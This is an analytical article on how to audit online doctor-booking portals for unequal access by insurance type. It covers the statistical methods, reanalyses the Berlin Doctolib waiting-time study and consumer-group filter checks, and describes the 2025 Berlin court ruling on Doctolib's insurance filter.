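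The auditor can check how much such errors matter by adding more of them. *PrivAudit* (2026), an audit of website privacy practices, flipped 5 percent of its yes-or-no labels at random and repeated this 1,000 times. Nine of its ten significant results stayed significant in at least 99.8 percent of the runs, and the exception was a relatively small difference. In the booking example, a 5 percent mismatch rate between identical queries corresponds to an error in about 2.6 percent of single queries. Flipping that share of the answers gives, on average, about 65 private-only and 18 statutory-only listings. The statistic falls to roughly 27, still far above 3.84.

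The result is harder to interpret if the control pairs also differ at 70 listings, 35 in each direction. An auditor who compared only the mismatch rates would then find no effect of insurance, because the totals are the same. But the mismatches in the paired test split 60 to 10. Insurance may be changing the direction of mismatches at listings whose results were already unstable, without adding many new mismatches. Or the private account may be in a favorable site experiment, which would affect all 400 listings at once and make the coin-toss calculation meaningless. Swapping the insurance between the accounts would help to tell these explanations apart.

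Query order distorts the comparison most when the tester always queries the private profile first. Suppose the control pairs, run in the same way, show 45 listings with a slot only in the first query and 5 with a slot only in the second. Query order alone then accounts for 40 listings of the 50-listing gap between the profiles. This leaves 10 listings attributable to insurance, with a margin of error of about 20 in either direction, so the real effect could be zero. McNemar's statistic is still 35.7, but mostly because of query order.

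### Comparing waits

For listings that offer both patients a slot, the auditor subtracts the private wait from the statutory wait and tests whether the differences center on zero. The paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences, so one extreme wait affects it much less than it affects the t-test.

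Suppose statutory patients wait 2, 3, 5, 7 and 120 days longer at five listings and 1 day less at a sixth. The average difference is about 23 days, but the median is 4. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.30, because the 120-day difference makes the average very uncertain. The Wilcoxon test gives 0.06. Waits on booking portals often include a few extreme values, so it makes sense to report the median and both tests. Both tests should be two-sided, since statutory patients sometimes get the earlier date.

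### Practices with several listings, and many specialties

All these tests assume that each listing is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 60 private-only listings belong to six large practices with ten listings each, while the 10 statutory-only listings belong to ten different practices. If each practice sets one rule for all its listings, the auditor has observed only 16 decisions, and 10 of them favor statutory patients.

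Lahey and Beasley's *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* discusses when to allow for such clusters. One way to do so is a cluster bootstrap, which Morosini and colleagues used for their invented users. For a portal, a program draws practices at random, with replacement, keeps all the listings of each practice it draws, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

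Testing each specialty separately also raises the risk of false alarms. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is 46 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each specialty is tested at the 0.4 percent level. A single test on the whole sample needs no correction but can hide differences that cancel out across specialties. Similarly, Morosini and colleagues found almost no average effect of age, gender or location on X feeds, although these details changed the feeds of some of their invented users in different directions.

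### How many listings to test

The necessary sample size depends on how often the two profiles get different answers, which the auditor rarely knows in advance. This is partly why Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, warn that the calculation is not straightforward. The auditor can estimate the rate of different answers by running a small pilot with control pairs.

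Let *D* be the share of listings where the answers differ and *d* the gap between the private-only and statutory-only shares. The usual target is an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent level, according to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*. The number of listings needed is then approximately:

*n* = [1.96 √*D* + 0.84 √(*D* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

The gap in the example is large enough that 86 listings would suffice. Detecting a gap of 4 points takes many more. If 7 percent of listings are private-only and 3 percent statutory-only, the auditor needs about 490. If chance mismatches raise these shares to 12 and 8 percent, the gap is still 4 points, but the auditor needs about 980. Querying the two profiles closer together in time reduces chance mismatches and can therefore halve the number of listings needed.

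Clustering further increases the number of listings needed, doubling it if each practice has three listings whose results have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the 4-point gap separately in each of 12 specialties, at the original mismatch rate and with the Bonferroni correction, would take about 860 listings per specialty, or more than 10,000 in total. The Berlin study had only 1,867 listings, so an audit of a single city may be able to detect a small gap overall but not in each specialty.

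## What audits in the United States and Berlin found

The first audit to compare insurance groups on a booking portal covered Zocdoc. In *Scheduling primary care appointments online* (2018), Kurtzman, Keshav and colleagues compared the appointments open to Medicaid patients with those open to privately insured patients. They sampled 4,150 physicians in 20 American cities, a sample more than twice the size of the one in the later Berlin audit. However, other researchers' summaries of the results seem to conflict.

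*Impact of Web-Based Self-Scheduling on Finalization of Well-Child Appointments* (North, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) cites the audit as good news for patients, quoting its conclusion that Zocdoc is "a promising method for obtaining reliable primary care appointments". Kreuzenbeck and Angerer introduce it as evidence of "systematic discrimination against Medicaid patients", but later report no difference in how soon patients could get an appointment, only that Medicaid patients had to travel farther. They attach this second description to the wrong reference, a 2024 study of how patients use online booking, but the details match the American audit. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Automated Patient Self-scheduling for Health Care Organizations* (Woodcock, 2022), apparently drawing on the same audit, mentions both longer distances and fewer doctors.

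These accounts are compatible. If fewer doctors on Zocdoc accept Medicaid, the nearest one who does will usually be farther away but may still have an appointment just as soon. As a rough guide, when doctors' offices are randomly located across a city, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a patient with a quarter as many doctors to choose from travels about twice as far. On this reading, the American gap was on the extensive margin (how many doctors accept Medicaid) rather than the intensive one (how soon they offer appointments). Whether it counts as discrimination depends on why fewer doctors were available. An obvious possible reason is that the others had no contract with Medicaid.

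None of the summaries gives the distances or the number of doctors open to each group, so they can't show how large the gap was. The audit is also at least eight years old and covered only primary care. According to Kreuzenbeck and Angerer, it did not simulate real bookings. Some of the times it counted may not have led to a suitable appointment, as often happened in vzbv's German test. Woodcock screened 1,726 records on patient self-scheduling but cites only one source for this disadvantage to Medicaid patients on portals.

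### Four weeks longer for statutory patients in Berlin

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer searched Doctolib between January 6 and February 26, 2025, using one profile with statutory insurance and one with private insurance. They left out dentistry and orthodontics, partly because a trial in Frankfurt had shown no difference by insurance. For each other specialty, they went through all the Berlin results within a single day, stopping when Doctolib began to list practices outside the city.

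For each listing, they followed the booking process almost to the end and noted the earliest date. They asked for a first consultation as a new patient or, if the practice did not offer one, a general appointment during consultation hours. Radiology listings had neither option, so they asked for an MRI scan of the hand, or a CT scan if necessary.

Of the 1,867 listings, 492 had at least one slot for each profile. The average wait at these listings was 50.4 days for the statutory patient and 22.6 days for the private patient, a difference of 27.8 days (95 percent confidence interval 23.6 to 31.9). The median waits were 37 and 7 days, so the private patient could get an appointment within a week at about half of these listings.

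Few individual listings had a gap close to the four-week average. The private patient was offered the earlier date at 283 listings (57.5 percent), the statutory patient at 37 (7.5 percent), and both were offered the same date at 172 (35 percent). At the 283 listings, the statutory patient waited an average of 61.9 days and the private patient 12.1 days, a gap of about seven weeks. The published averages imply that at the 37 listings, the private patient waited about 11 days longer on average.

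Ninety-six practices also offered the statutory profile self-pay services that they either did not offer the private profile or offered in a different form. These services included enhanced screening packages, longer consultations and cosmetic procedures. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer suggest that some practices promote them to statutory patients as a second source of income.

This finding is less certain than the one on waiting times because it appears only in the paper's discussion, without the number of practices checked for such offers. If all 96 belong to the 492 listings, the share is about one in five. Some of the difference may also come from how services are labeled, since private insurance may cover a service that statutory patients have to pay for themselves, so private patients would not need a self-pay option for it.

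### Large differences between specialties

The table gives average waits in days. The last column shows how many listings had an earlier date for the private patient, the same date for both, and an earlier date for the statutory patient.

| Specialty | Listings | Statutory wait | Private wait | Difference | Private earlier / same / statutory earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedics | 159 | 36.2 | 11.2 | 25.0 | 121 / 29 / 9 |
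| Obstetrics and gynecology | 103 | 57.9 | 37.9 | 20.1 | 46 / 41 / 16 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 75 | 50.6 | 19.9 | 30.7 | 45 / 27 / 3 |
| Radiology | 38 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 15 / 21 / 2 |
| Urology | 35 | 81.7 | 31.6 | 50.0 | 23 / 10 / 2 |
| Ophthalmology | 20 | 48.6 | 17.2 | 31.4 | 8 / 11 / 1 |
| Dermatology | 18 | 63.0 | 47.4 | 15.6 | 6 / 11 / 1 |
| Cardiology | 14 | 174.8 | 44.1 | 130.7 | 11 / 2 / 1 |
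| General surgery | 13 | 51.9 | 17.0 | 34.9 | 7 / 5 / 1 |
| Pediatrics | 12 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 / 12 / 0 |
| Vascular surgery | 3 | 39.7 | 51.7 | −12.0 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| Neurology | 2 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 0 |

Orthopedics, gynecology, and ear, nose and throat medicine supply more than two thirds of the listings, so the overall average mostly reflects those three. Cardiology has by far the largest gap, with median waits of 206 days for the statutory patient and 2 days for the private one. Its 14 listings account for about 13 percent of all the extra days that statutory patients waited. Without them, the overall difference would fall to about 25 days.

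All 12 pediatric listings showed both profiles the same date. Doctolib let patients choose between statutory and private insurance in this specialty too, so practices do not necessarily use that choice to offer different dates.

In neurology, only 2 of 405 registered specialists offered statutory patients an appointment on Doctolib, though the true share may be higher because the register's category is broader than Doctolib's. The average wait of 82 days is therefore almost meaningless as a description of access to neurologists in Berlin, because most statutory patients who searched on Doctolib would have found no neurologist offering them an appointment.

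Kreuzenbeck and Angerer could test nine specialties for statistical significance. The difference was significant in eight, with dermatology falling just short, and in six after a Bonferroni correction. They advise caution about comparing specialties, since several have fewer than 20 listings. They also searched each specialty on a different day, so a ranking of specialties could partly reflect the day of the search. The choice of day would not create a gap between the two profiles, because they searched for both on the same day.

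### Could something other than insurance explain the gap?

The two profiles differed in age and sex as well as insurance, because the researchers used real people's new accounts. The statutory patient was a 42-year-old man and the private patient a 36-year-old woman. This is most problematic in gynecology, where the man was trying to book 103 of the appointments. If practices had turned him away or delayed him because of his sex, the result would have looked like an effect of insurance. But leaving gynecology out raises the overall difference to about 30 days, so his treatment there can't be the main explanation.

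The insurance swap is the stronger evidence, because the earlier dates went with private insurance at every retested listing (up to 20 in each specialty, or 240 in all). The listings came from the top of Doctolib's results, so they were not a random sample.

The perfect agreement is also a little surprising. If each listing had a 1 percent chance of changing its earliest date between the two rounds, the chance of seeing no change in any of the 240 listings would be 9 percent. Perhaps few patients booked or canceled in that time, or the researchers did not count small changes as exceptions. A shift of a day or two would barely affect a four-week gap.

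Kreuzenbeck and Angerer state that all their tests were one-tailed, but the published p-values appear to be two-tailed. A one-tailed test checks for a difference in only one direction, here a longer wait for statutory patients. This halves the p-value and makes it easier to call a result significant. For five cardiology listings in one of the paper's later checks, the t-value of 1.63 corresponds to a p-value of 0.09 in a one-tailed test and 0.18 in a two-tailed test, and the paper gives 0.18. The choice of test makes no difference for the whole sample, because the t-value is 13.05 and either test would give a p-value far below 0.001.

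A more serious statistical problem is that the researchers counted every combination of doctor and location as a separate practice, so their confidence interval doesn't account for clustering within practices. In an extreme case, where the listings come in groups of ten with identical gaps, the interval would widen considerably, to about 15 to 41 days, but would stay clearly above zero.

### Numbers that don't match

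To check whether a few very long waits accounted for the difference, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer removed the "top 5%" and found that it fell from 27.8 to 23.1 days. However, they removed 44 of the 492 listings, which is 9 percent; 5 percent would be about 25. Most likely, they cut the longest 5 percent of waits for each profile separately, and a few listings were in the top 5 percent for both profiles.

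The exclusion removed 9 of the 14 cardiology listings, and the gap among the remaining five was no longer significant. Excluding the longest waits also tends to exclude the largest gaps. The result is therefore robust to a strict test, but 23.1 days is not a better estimate of the difference than 27.8.

Several other figures are inconsistent:

- The abstract gives average waits of 37.5 days for statutory patients and 38.2 for private patients at the 172 listings with equal dates. By definition, these averages must be the same, and the results section gives 37.6 for both.
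- The paper reports the same effect size, 0.59, before and after the exclusion. This measure is roughly the average difference divided by its standard deviation, which gives about 0.70 after the exclusion (23.1 / 33.1).
- The estimate that 12.6 percent of Berlin's registered specialists offered statutory appointments on Doctolib does not follow from the counts beside it, since 492 of 4,123 is 11.9 percent.
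- The abstract and the results also give different values for a correlation between waiting time and a listing's position in the search results.

These look like copying or rounding errors, and none changes the main result. The specialty averages, weighted by the number of listings, do give an overall difference of 27.8 days.

### Do faster private appointments lengthen the statutory wait?

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also compare the 283 listings that offered the private patient an earlier date with the 172 that offered both patients the same date. The statutory patient waited 24.3 days longer at the 283 listings than at the 172, and the private patient waited 25.5 days less. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer conclude that practices offering faster private appointments "correspondingly increased" the wait for statutory patients.

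The comparison can't show this, because sorting listings by who has the earlier date produces a similar pattern by itself. Suppose that at every listing, each patient's earliest date is a random day between 0 and 60. At the listings where the private date comes first, the private wait will average 20 days and the statutory wait 40, even though no practice has delayed one patient to make room for another.

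The numbers also don't fit a simple exchange of places between private and statutory patients. If 11 percent of a practice's patients are private, as in the general population, and each gets an appointment 25.5 days sooner by swapping with statutory patients, the average statutory patient waits only about 3 days longer (25.5 × 0.11 / 0.89). This check is rough, since a first available date is not an average wait and some practices have more private patients, but it suggests that the listings also differ in other ways. For example, orthopedics makes up 43 percent of the listings that favored the private patient and only 17 percent of those with equal dates.

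### Listings with nothing for statutory patients

The waiting times exclude every listing that was open to only one group. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer report that private patients had more than twice as many practices to choose from. In four specialties (gynecology, dermatology, urology, and ear, nose and throat medicine), they recorded 801 listings. A private patient could book at 493 of them, but only 231 had slots for both profiles. The other 262, or 53 percent of the listings open to private patients, had no slots for the statutory patient. Another passage in the paper gives the number open to both as 175, which would raise this share to 65 percent.

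In these specialties, listings therefore offered statutory patients no appointment at least as often as they offered them a later one. Some of the 262 listings probably belong to doctors who are not authorized to treat statutory patients, so the figure does not measure how often practices chose to exclude statutory patients. The paper omits the number of listings open only to statutory patients, which an auditor would need for a McNemar test.

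The researchers documented every listing, including those without appointments, and Kreuzenbeck and Angerer offer the full dataset on request. The missing numbers, the shares of all 1,867 listings that offered each profile a slot within 7, 14 or 30 days, should therefore be recoverable.

This dataset cannot show how practices outside Berlin or on other portals behave. Doctors also pay to be on Doctolib, and those who do may be more digitally minded, work in larger practices or have more private patients than average. Portals elsewhere have the same selection problem. *Wait Times for Scheduling Appointments for Prevention of Macrovascular and Microvascular Complications* found that Zocdoc offered appointments with only 11 percent of cardiologists and 23 percent of endocrinologists in New York.

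### How the results compare with telephone audits

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer conclude that the gap on Doctolib is at the upper end of what German telephone audits have found, or above it. They list several of these studies:

- Breitenbach and Heinrich (2023) found that statutory patients waited 15 days longer on average in major cities.
- Heinrich, Wübker and Wuckel (2018) found gaps of 14 to 23 days in a densely populated region outside Berlin.
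- Muschol and Gissel (2021) found 9 days in Bavaria in 2019 and 6 days in 2020.
- Werbeck and colleagues found 13 weekdays across 36 counties.
- An earlier audit, *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, found 5 to 25 working days, depending on the specialty and treatment.

The last two studies count working days, while the Berlin study counts calendar days. Thirteen working days are about 18 calendar days, and 25 are about 35. The online difference of 27.8 days is therefore larger than most of the telephone results but smaller than the largest. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also describe the online gap as "23 to 32 days", which is close to the confidence interval for their average, but the gap across specialties ranges from −12 to 131 days.

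The online gap is hardly unusual in relative terms. Werbeck and colleagues found that statutory patients waited twice as long as private ones, and on Doctolib they waited 2.2 times as long. If everyone's wait grows by half, the gap in days also grows by half, while the ratio stays the same. A larger gap in days may therefore mean only that the doctors are busier.

In the United States, by contrast, telephone audits have mainly found that Medicaid patients are less likely to get an appointment at all. *Medicaid Patients Have Greater Difficulty Scheduling Health Care Appointments*, a meta-analysis of 34 audits, found that they were 1.6 times less likely than privately insured patients to get a primary care appointment and 3.3 times less likely to get one with a specialist. At those ratios, if 80 percent of privately insured callers got an appointment, 50 percent of Medicaid callers would get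 one in primary care and 24 percent would get one with a specialist.

Evidence on American waiting times is mixed. The Illinois audit of children's specialists found a gap, but *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* did not. In line with the broader pattern, the Zocdoc audit found fewer doctors for Medicaid patients but similar appointment dates. It covered only primary care, and the telephone evidence suggests the gap would be wider among specialists.

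### Why a larger gap online does not mean that portals widen it

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer suggest that a portal could narrow the gap by standardizing scheduling, or widen it by helping practices separate the groups more strictly. They consider the second more plausible because the gap they found is larger than those in the telephone studies. But the telephone studies covered different practices, places, years and treatments, and any of these differences could account for an extra week or two.

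The two methods also cover different appointments, since a receptionist may offer a caller times that never appear online. Suppose a practice can see both statutory and private patients in 12 days. It puts its private appointments on the portal but keeps its early statutory appointments for people who phone, so the first statutory slot online is in 40 days. The gap is 28 days online and zero by phone. The online gap would disadvantage statutory patients who can book only online, but it would not show that the practice's statutory patients wait longer overall.

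A better comparison would test the same practices in the same week, online and by phone, under both types of insurance. Subtracting the gap in waiting times by phone from the gap online would show how much larger it is on the portal. For example, if statutory patients wait 40 days online and 30 by phone, while private patients wait 12 days either way, the gap is 28 days online and 18 by phone, a difference of 10 days.

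Zocdoc's *Ending Ghost Networks* (2026) shows that the same clinicians can be compared across booking channels on a large scale. The company ran a "secret shopper" study of about 1,000 American providers, all bookable on its portal, and had them called by phone. However, it chose only providers with appointments for new patients, so their availability on Zocdoc is weak evidence of online access in general. A study of insurance would need a sample chosen independently of what the portal showed, and would have to repeat every search and call under a second type of insurance.

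Even that would only compare two ways of booking at practices that already use a portal. A practice may have changed what it offers callers when it joined, for example by moving its early private appointments online. To find out whether portals widen the gap, researchers would have to measure both groups' waits before and after practices join, and compare the change with any change at similar practices that have not joined.

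## Finding where in the booking process insurance changes the offer

The Berlin study recorded the earliest date each patient could book, which is enough to show that insurance matters but not at which step. A statutory patient may get no appointment because the search results omit the practice, because the practice has closed one visit type to statutory patients, or because the last screen shows that it takes only private patients. Each problem has a different remedy, and an auditor can often find the step responsible by changing one detail of the search at a time.

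### Six points where a rule can act

A filtering rule can apply at any point from the search results to the waiting room. The table shows what a patient with statutory insurance would see at each point and what else could cause it.

| Point in the booking | What the statutory patient sees | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The practice is missing | The order of the results has changed |
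| Listing | The practice appears without any times | The calendar is full |
| Choice of visit type | The right reason for the visit is missing or blocked | The practice takes no new patients for it |
| Calendar | Fewer or later times than a private patient sees | Another patient has just booked |
| Last screens before booking | A notice that the practice is private or that the visit costs money | The practice shows everyone the same notice |
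| After booking | A cancellation, or a refusal at the reception desk | The practice takes only members of a particular scheme |

Patients cannot tell that a practice is missing from their search results unless they already know it exists. An auditor needs a second list for comparison, such as the private patient's results, and can then open the page of each missing practice directly by its web address. If the statutory patient finds bookable slots there, the search has left out a practice that would have taken them. If the page has no slots either, the portal may be omitting practices with nothing to offer this patient, in which case the cause is in a later step of the booking process.

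Listings without times often carry a notice that is worth saving but easy to overinterpret. In vzbv's February 2025 check, 15 results showed no times, 13 of them on Doctolib and 2 on Jameda. Where Doctolib's notice limited online booking to existing patients, vzbv points out that the search did not indicate whether the tester was one. The notice therefore described a general setting of the listing, and a private patient might have seen it too.

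A visit type can also be visible but not bookable. At eight gynecology listings on Doctolib, the testers saw cancer screening with ultrasound in the menu but could not book it as new patients. Patients normally pay for the ultrasound themselves, which the menu did not make clear. A tester who noted only "visit type present" would have missed that the visit was closed to new patients and not covered by their insurance.

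The calendar is the hardest place to detect an insurance-dependent rule with only one insurance profile. A statutory patient who sees three open slots next month has no reason to suspect that a private patient sees ten this week. The Berlin team therefore needed two profiles to find the four-week difference, because nothing on the statutory patient's screen showed it.

Notices that appear late in the booking are easier to document, because an auditor can number the screens and record the one on which a cost or restriction first appears. Two of the six general practices that Jameda showed vzbv's testers were purely private, and one disclosed this only during the booking. A portal that shows the cost beside the appointment time and one that shows it four screens later both disclose it, but patients using the second will have spent more effort before they see it.

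### Refusals that happen after booking

An audit that stops before the last click counts a booking as available if the form would accept it. It can't detect whether the practice would later cancel the appointment or the receptionist would turn the patient away.

vzbv's testers came across a way this could happen. Three of the general practice appointments on Doctolib were open only to patients in *hausarztzentrierte Versorgung*, a scheme in which statutory patients agree to consult one general practitioner first about nearly all their health problems. The booking pages neither explained the scheme nor warned of any restriction. A patient outside the scheme could therefore have booked a time, only for the practice to refuse treatment at short notice or require enrollment. The testers made no bookings, so they could not check whether either happened.

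Such refusals would make the gap between insurance groups look too small if they mostly affect statutory patients. In the earlier invented example of 400 listings, the statutory patient could book at 210 and the private patient at 260, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If practices later refused one in ten of the statutory patient's bookings and none of the private patient's, the statutory figure would fall to 189, and the true gap would be almost 18 points.

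Complaints give some idea of what happens after booking. In a report on self-pay services, vzbv (2025) collected patients' accounts of doctors charging them privately for treatment that statutory insurance generally covers. People who respond to a call for complaints are not a random sample, so their accounts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Some of these patients also never used a portal. To measure how common refusals are, researchers would have to follow real patients from booking to visit, or compare bookings with the practices' own records.

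*Doctolib-Marktcheck des vzbv*, a blog post about the federation's 2026 check, reports that some practices threatened on their booking pages to charge patients a fee if their stated reason for booking did not match the more expensive service they had booked. An auditor can save such a warning but cannot tell from it whether any practice has charged the fee.

### Changing one input at a time

To locate a rule, the auditor starts with a listing where the two insurance profiles get different results and finds the first screen where the results differ. The auditor then changes one other input, such as whether the patient is new to the practice, and keeps the rest the same.

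Suppose a new patient with statutory insurance finds no times for a first consultation with an orthopedist, while a new patient with private insurance finds six. Opening the listing directly gives the same result, so the search results are not the cause. When the auditor tells the portal that the statutory patient has visited the practice before, six times appear. Private patients find six times whether or not they have visited before. Only new statutory patients see an empty calendar, so the practice is apparently closed only to them.

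The auditor could have made the opposite mistake by changing only the insurance. The portal would then have shown the private patient six appointment times, suggesting a rule against all statutory patients. Changing one input at a time works only if the auditor repeats the test from more than one starting point.

The number of queries needed to test every combination grows quickly. Four inputs with two options each (insurance, new or existing patient, visit type, and search or direct link) require 16. The auditor can start with eight by running the original search and three variations, each changing one non-insurance input, under both types of insurance. This would find the orthopedist's rule, but it could miss a rule that requires two of the other inputs to change together, such as a visit type open only to existing patients. The auditor can run the remaining combinations at the few listings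 where the eight results don't make sense.

Insurance may be more than one input. On Jameda, for example, switching from "statutory with self-pay" to "private" changes two things at once. If a portal has both an insurance filter and a later question about insurance, the auditor can switch the filter off and still answer "statutory" in the form. If a slot appears only with the filter off, but the form accepts the statutory patient without a charge, the filter has hidden a slot the patient could have used.

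### Two ways a filter can be wrong

This last test reveals one of two errors. The filter may hide a slot that the patient could use under their own insurance (a hiding error) or display a slot that their insurance does not cover (a showing error). The hiding error rate is the share of usable slots that the filter hides, and the showing error rate is the share of displayed slots that the insurance does not cover.

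Suppose a practice has 20 free slots, all of them open to private patients, and the booking form would accept a statutory patient at the insurer's expense for 10. With the statutory filter on, the portal divides them as follows:

| | Statutory insurance pays | Patient would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter shows the slot** | 8 | 4 (showing errors) |
| **Filter hides the slot** | 2 (hiding errors) | 6 |

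The hiding error rate is 20 percent (2 out of 10), and the showing error rate is 33 percent (4 out of 12). The two errors partly cancel out in a simple count, because the patient sees 12 slots and a perfect filter would show 10. Only 8 of the 12 slots shown are useful to a patient who does not want to pay.

The example also shows the difference between a faulty filter and unequal access. The private patient can book 12 more slots than the statutory patient (20 against 8). Fixing the filter would reduce this difference to 10, because the practice has opened the other 10 slots only to privately insured and self-paying patients. Hiding those slots from statutory patients would be correct filtering, whether or not the practice's decision is fair.

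An auditor can find showing errors by selecting statutory insurance and following each displayed slot to the last screen. Finding hiding errors requires a second source of slots, because the filtered page doesn't show what is missing. An unfiltered search or the private patient's results may provide one. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Hamburger Policy Briefs Patientenpolitik* (2025) notes that slots open only to statutory patients are rare, so a private patient should see nearly everything the practice has put online.

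The same policy brief offers an explanation for showing errors. Anyone can pay for a visit, so a portal can argue that a self-pay appointment is open to statutory patients too. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg regards this argument as a pretext and suspects that portals have an interest in promoting such appointments. The disagreement is about whether the filter should show every appointment a statutory patient may book, including self-pay ones, or only those their insurance will pay for. A patient who selects "statutory" almost certainly wants the latter.

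A filter for covered slots needs to check whether a slot accepts statutory insurance and ignore whether it also accepts other forms of payment. On a system like samedi's, a practice can open the same visit type to statutory patients and self-payers, and a filter that removed every slot open to self-payers would hide it from both. If 7 of the 10 covered slots in the example were also open to self-payers, the statutory patient would see only 3.

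### What the 2025 check found about the filters

vzbv's two checks measured showing errors, along with other obstacles to booking. In the 2025 check, the two portals contributed about equally to the low total of 29 suitable bookings from 65 results with a time: 21 of 47 on Doctolib and 8 of 18 on Jameda. The differences between types of visit were larger:

| Search | Suitable on Doctolib | Suitable on Jameda |
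|---|---|---|
| General practice | 9 of 20 results | 4 of 6 |
| Gynecology | 5 of 20 | 4 of 13 |
| Skin cancer screening | 7 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

In gynecology, all five suitable Doctolib results were in Hamburg. In the Berlin district, only four of the ten listings showed any times, and none had an appointment for a new patient. Three of the four suitable results on Jameda were outside the district the testers had searched. Someone who needed a gynecologist nearby would have found even fewer suitable results than the table shows.

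Insurance was only one reason for these failures, and some were not independent of each other. The four Doctolib listings that offered skin cancer screening only as a self-pay service probably belonged to four doctors in Hamburg. According to vzbv, these doctors were apparently in the same group practice, which charged 115 euros for a digital screening and from 35 euros for a quick check of a few moles. If so, one practice's decision would account for all four results.

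### The 2026 check of visit types

More than a year later, vzbv tested Doctolib again. It announced in a press release, republished in Deutsches Verbände Forum's *Trotz Filter*, that statutory patients still saw self-pay appointments and appointments at private practices after setting the filter. Treskow (2026), in *Verbraucherzentrale*, reports that the testers examined 349 visit types at 37 gynecology and dermatology practices in Berlin and Hamburg, and that 144 of the visit types (41 percent) indicated that the patient would have to pay. At 20 of the 37 practices, at least one visit type mentioned a possible fee for missing the appointment.

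Dermatology did much worse than gynecology. The testers could classify only 49 of its 121 visit types as services that statutory insurance regularly covers, and the practices offered 28 of those 49 only to self-payers. That leaves 21 covered visit types, or 17 percent of the 121, that were available without payment. According to *Doctolib-Marktcheck des vzbv*, more than three quarters of the dermatology visit types carried a self-pay label. If so, at most 23 percent of the gynecology visit types can have carried one, so the overall share of 41 percent describes neither specialty well.

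News reports differ on whether all 144 visit types required payment. Treskow writes that they did, while *Doctolib-App*, an article on a German iPhone site, refers only to signs of "possible" self-payment. The difference matters because a dermatologist might charge for one version of an examination and not for another. WinFuture's *Kostenfalle Doctolib* (2026) claims that more than one in three appointments arranged through the portal requires payment. The check cannot show this, because the testers counted menu entries rather than booked appointments.

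A count of menu entries also depends on how finely each practice divides its services. Suppose a dermatologist offers a covered consultation with 50 open slots and nine self-pay cosmetic treatments with one slot each. Self-pay makes up 90 percent of the visit types, but a statutory patient can book 50 of the 59 slots under their insurance. If the consultation is fully booked, the self-pay share of visit types is still 90 percent, but the patient has no covered slot to book. A better measure for patients would be the share of practices with at least one covered slot for the service they need.

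For the same reason, the two checks cannot show whether Doctolib's filter improved or got worse. The 2025 check counted listings, included general practices, and treated a booking as unsuitable for many reasons besides cost. To measure a change, the testers would have to return to the same practices and count the same thing.

According to WinFuture, Doctolib responded that the technical processes were complex and that some practices had set up the software incorrectly. A practice has to choose many settings when it joins, and some of these choices can cause errors. The company added that it was introducing technical changes step by step. Incorrect settings could plausibly explain some of the results, but the reply contains no figures on how many practices had them.

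### Why a statutory tester alone cannot show unequal access

vzbv's 2025 check did not include a private patient for comparison, so it reveals little about the size or direction of the gap between the groups. The 29 suitable bookings are 36 percent of the 80 results. The gap could therefore range from 64 percentage points in the private patient's favor, if a private patient could have booked at all 80, to 36 points against, if a private patient could have booked at none. Neither extreme is likely, but the test has no data that would narrow the range.

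Some of the obstacles would certainly have affected private patients too. A gynecologist who takes no new patients may also refuse private ones, and a skin screening missing from the menu may be missing for everyone. Other obstacles, such as purely private practices, affect statutory patients by definition. A second run through the same 80 results as a private patient would have shown which obstacles depended on insurance.

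The 2026 figures have the same limitation because they describe what appeared with the statutory filter on. *Doctolib-Marktcheck des vzbv* mentions that the price of the same service depended on the patient's insurance, but it gives no number of cases, and a lower price would not show that anyone got an earlier appointment.

The checks are just as useful for their own purpose. If a portal promises to show only appointments under statutory insurance, a single self-pay appointment is enough to show that the promise is false. An auditor does not need a private patient to establish this, and the Berlin court did not need one either.

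### The Berlin judgment

vzbv sued Doctolib in April 2025 after patients had complained to consumer advice centers. vzbv (2024) had already demanded that portals stop showing self-pay appointments to statutory patients who had set the filter. In court, the federation argued that the filter was misleading because its results still included private practices.

Berlin Regional Court II agreed in its judgment of November 18, 2025 (case number 52 O 149/25). According to heise online's *Berlin Regional Court*, the judges decided that the filter led patients to expect appointments they could bill to their statutory insurer without paying in advance. They ordered Doctolib to stop showing, while the filter is on, appointments at private practices that treat statutory patients only if they pay for themselves.

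Doctolib argued that statutory patients can claim back the cost of private treatment from their insurer. The court rejected this because private doctors' fees regularly exceed what the insurer reimburses. In a hypothetical case where a private consultation costs 200 euros and the insurer refunds 60, the patient still pays 140 euros for a visit that the filter presented as covered.

Doctolib did display a warning before the patient confirmed the booking. In one example from vzbv, the warning was a private practice's request that statutory patients bring 200 euros in cash. The judges considered such a warning too late to correct the false impression, which began when the appointment appeared in the search results. By the time patients read it, they might accept the cost rather than start their search again.

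The judgment became public only in January 2026, so several reports on the second vzbv check date the judgment to that month. Doctolib's appeal is now before the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, according to Haufe's *Gericht untersagt irreführende Filterfunktion bei Arztterminen*. Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen's *Doctolib wegen Irreführung verurteilt* (2026) confirms that the ruling was not final on April 29, 2026. Treskow mentions the appeal in July but reports no decision.

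The 2026 figures cannot establish WinFuture's claim that Doctolib has ignored the ruling. The 144 visit types include cosmetic treatments, which dermatologists who accept statutory insurance may also offer for a fee. According to heise online, the ban covers only practices that treat statutory patients exclusively as self-payers. Haufe describes it more broadly, as a ban on using the filter in its present form. On the narrower reading, an auditor checking whether Doctolib complies would have to count private practices separately from self-pay services at other practices.

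Even full compliance would not give statutory patients earlier appointments. It would remove the slots they are shown but cannot book under their insurance, so they would see fewer slots and could still book just as many. An audit that counted only displayed slots would then report a wider gap between the insurance groups, even though the portal's display had become more accurate.

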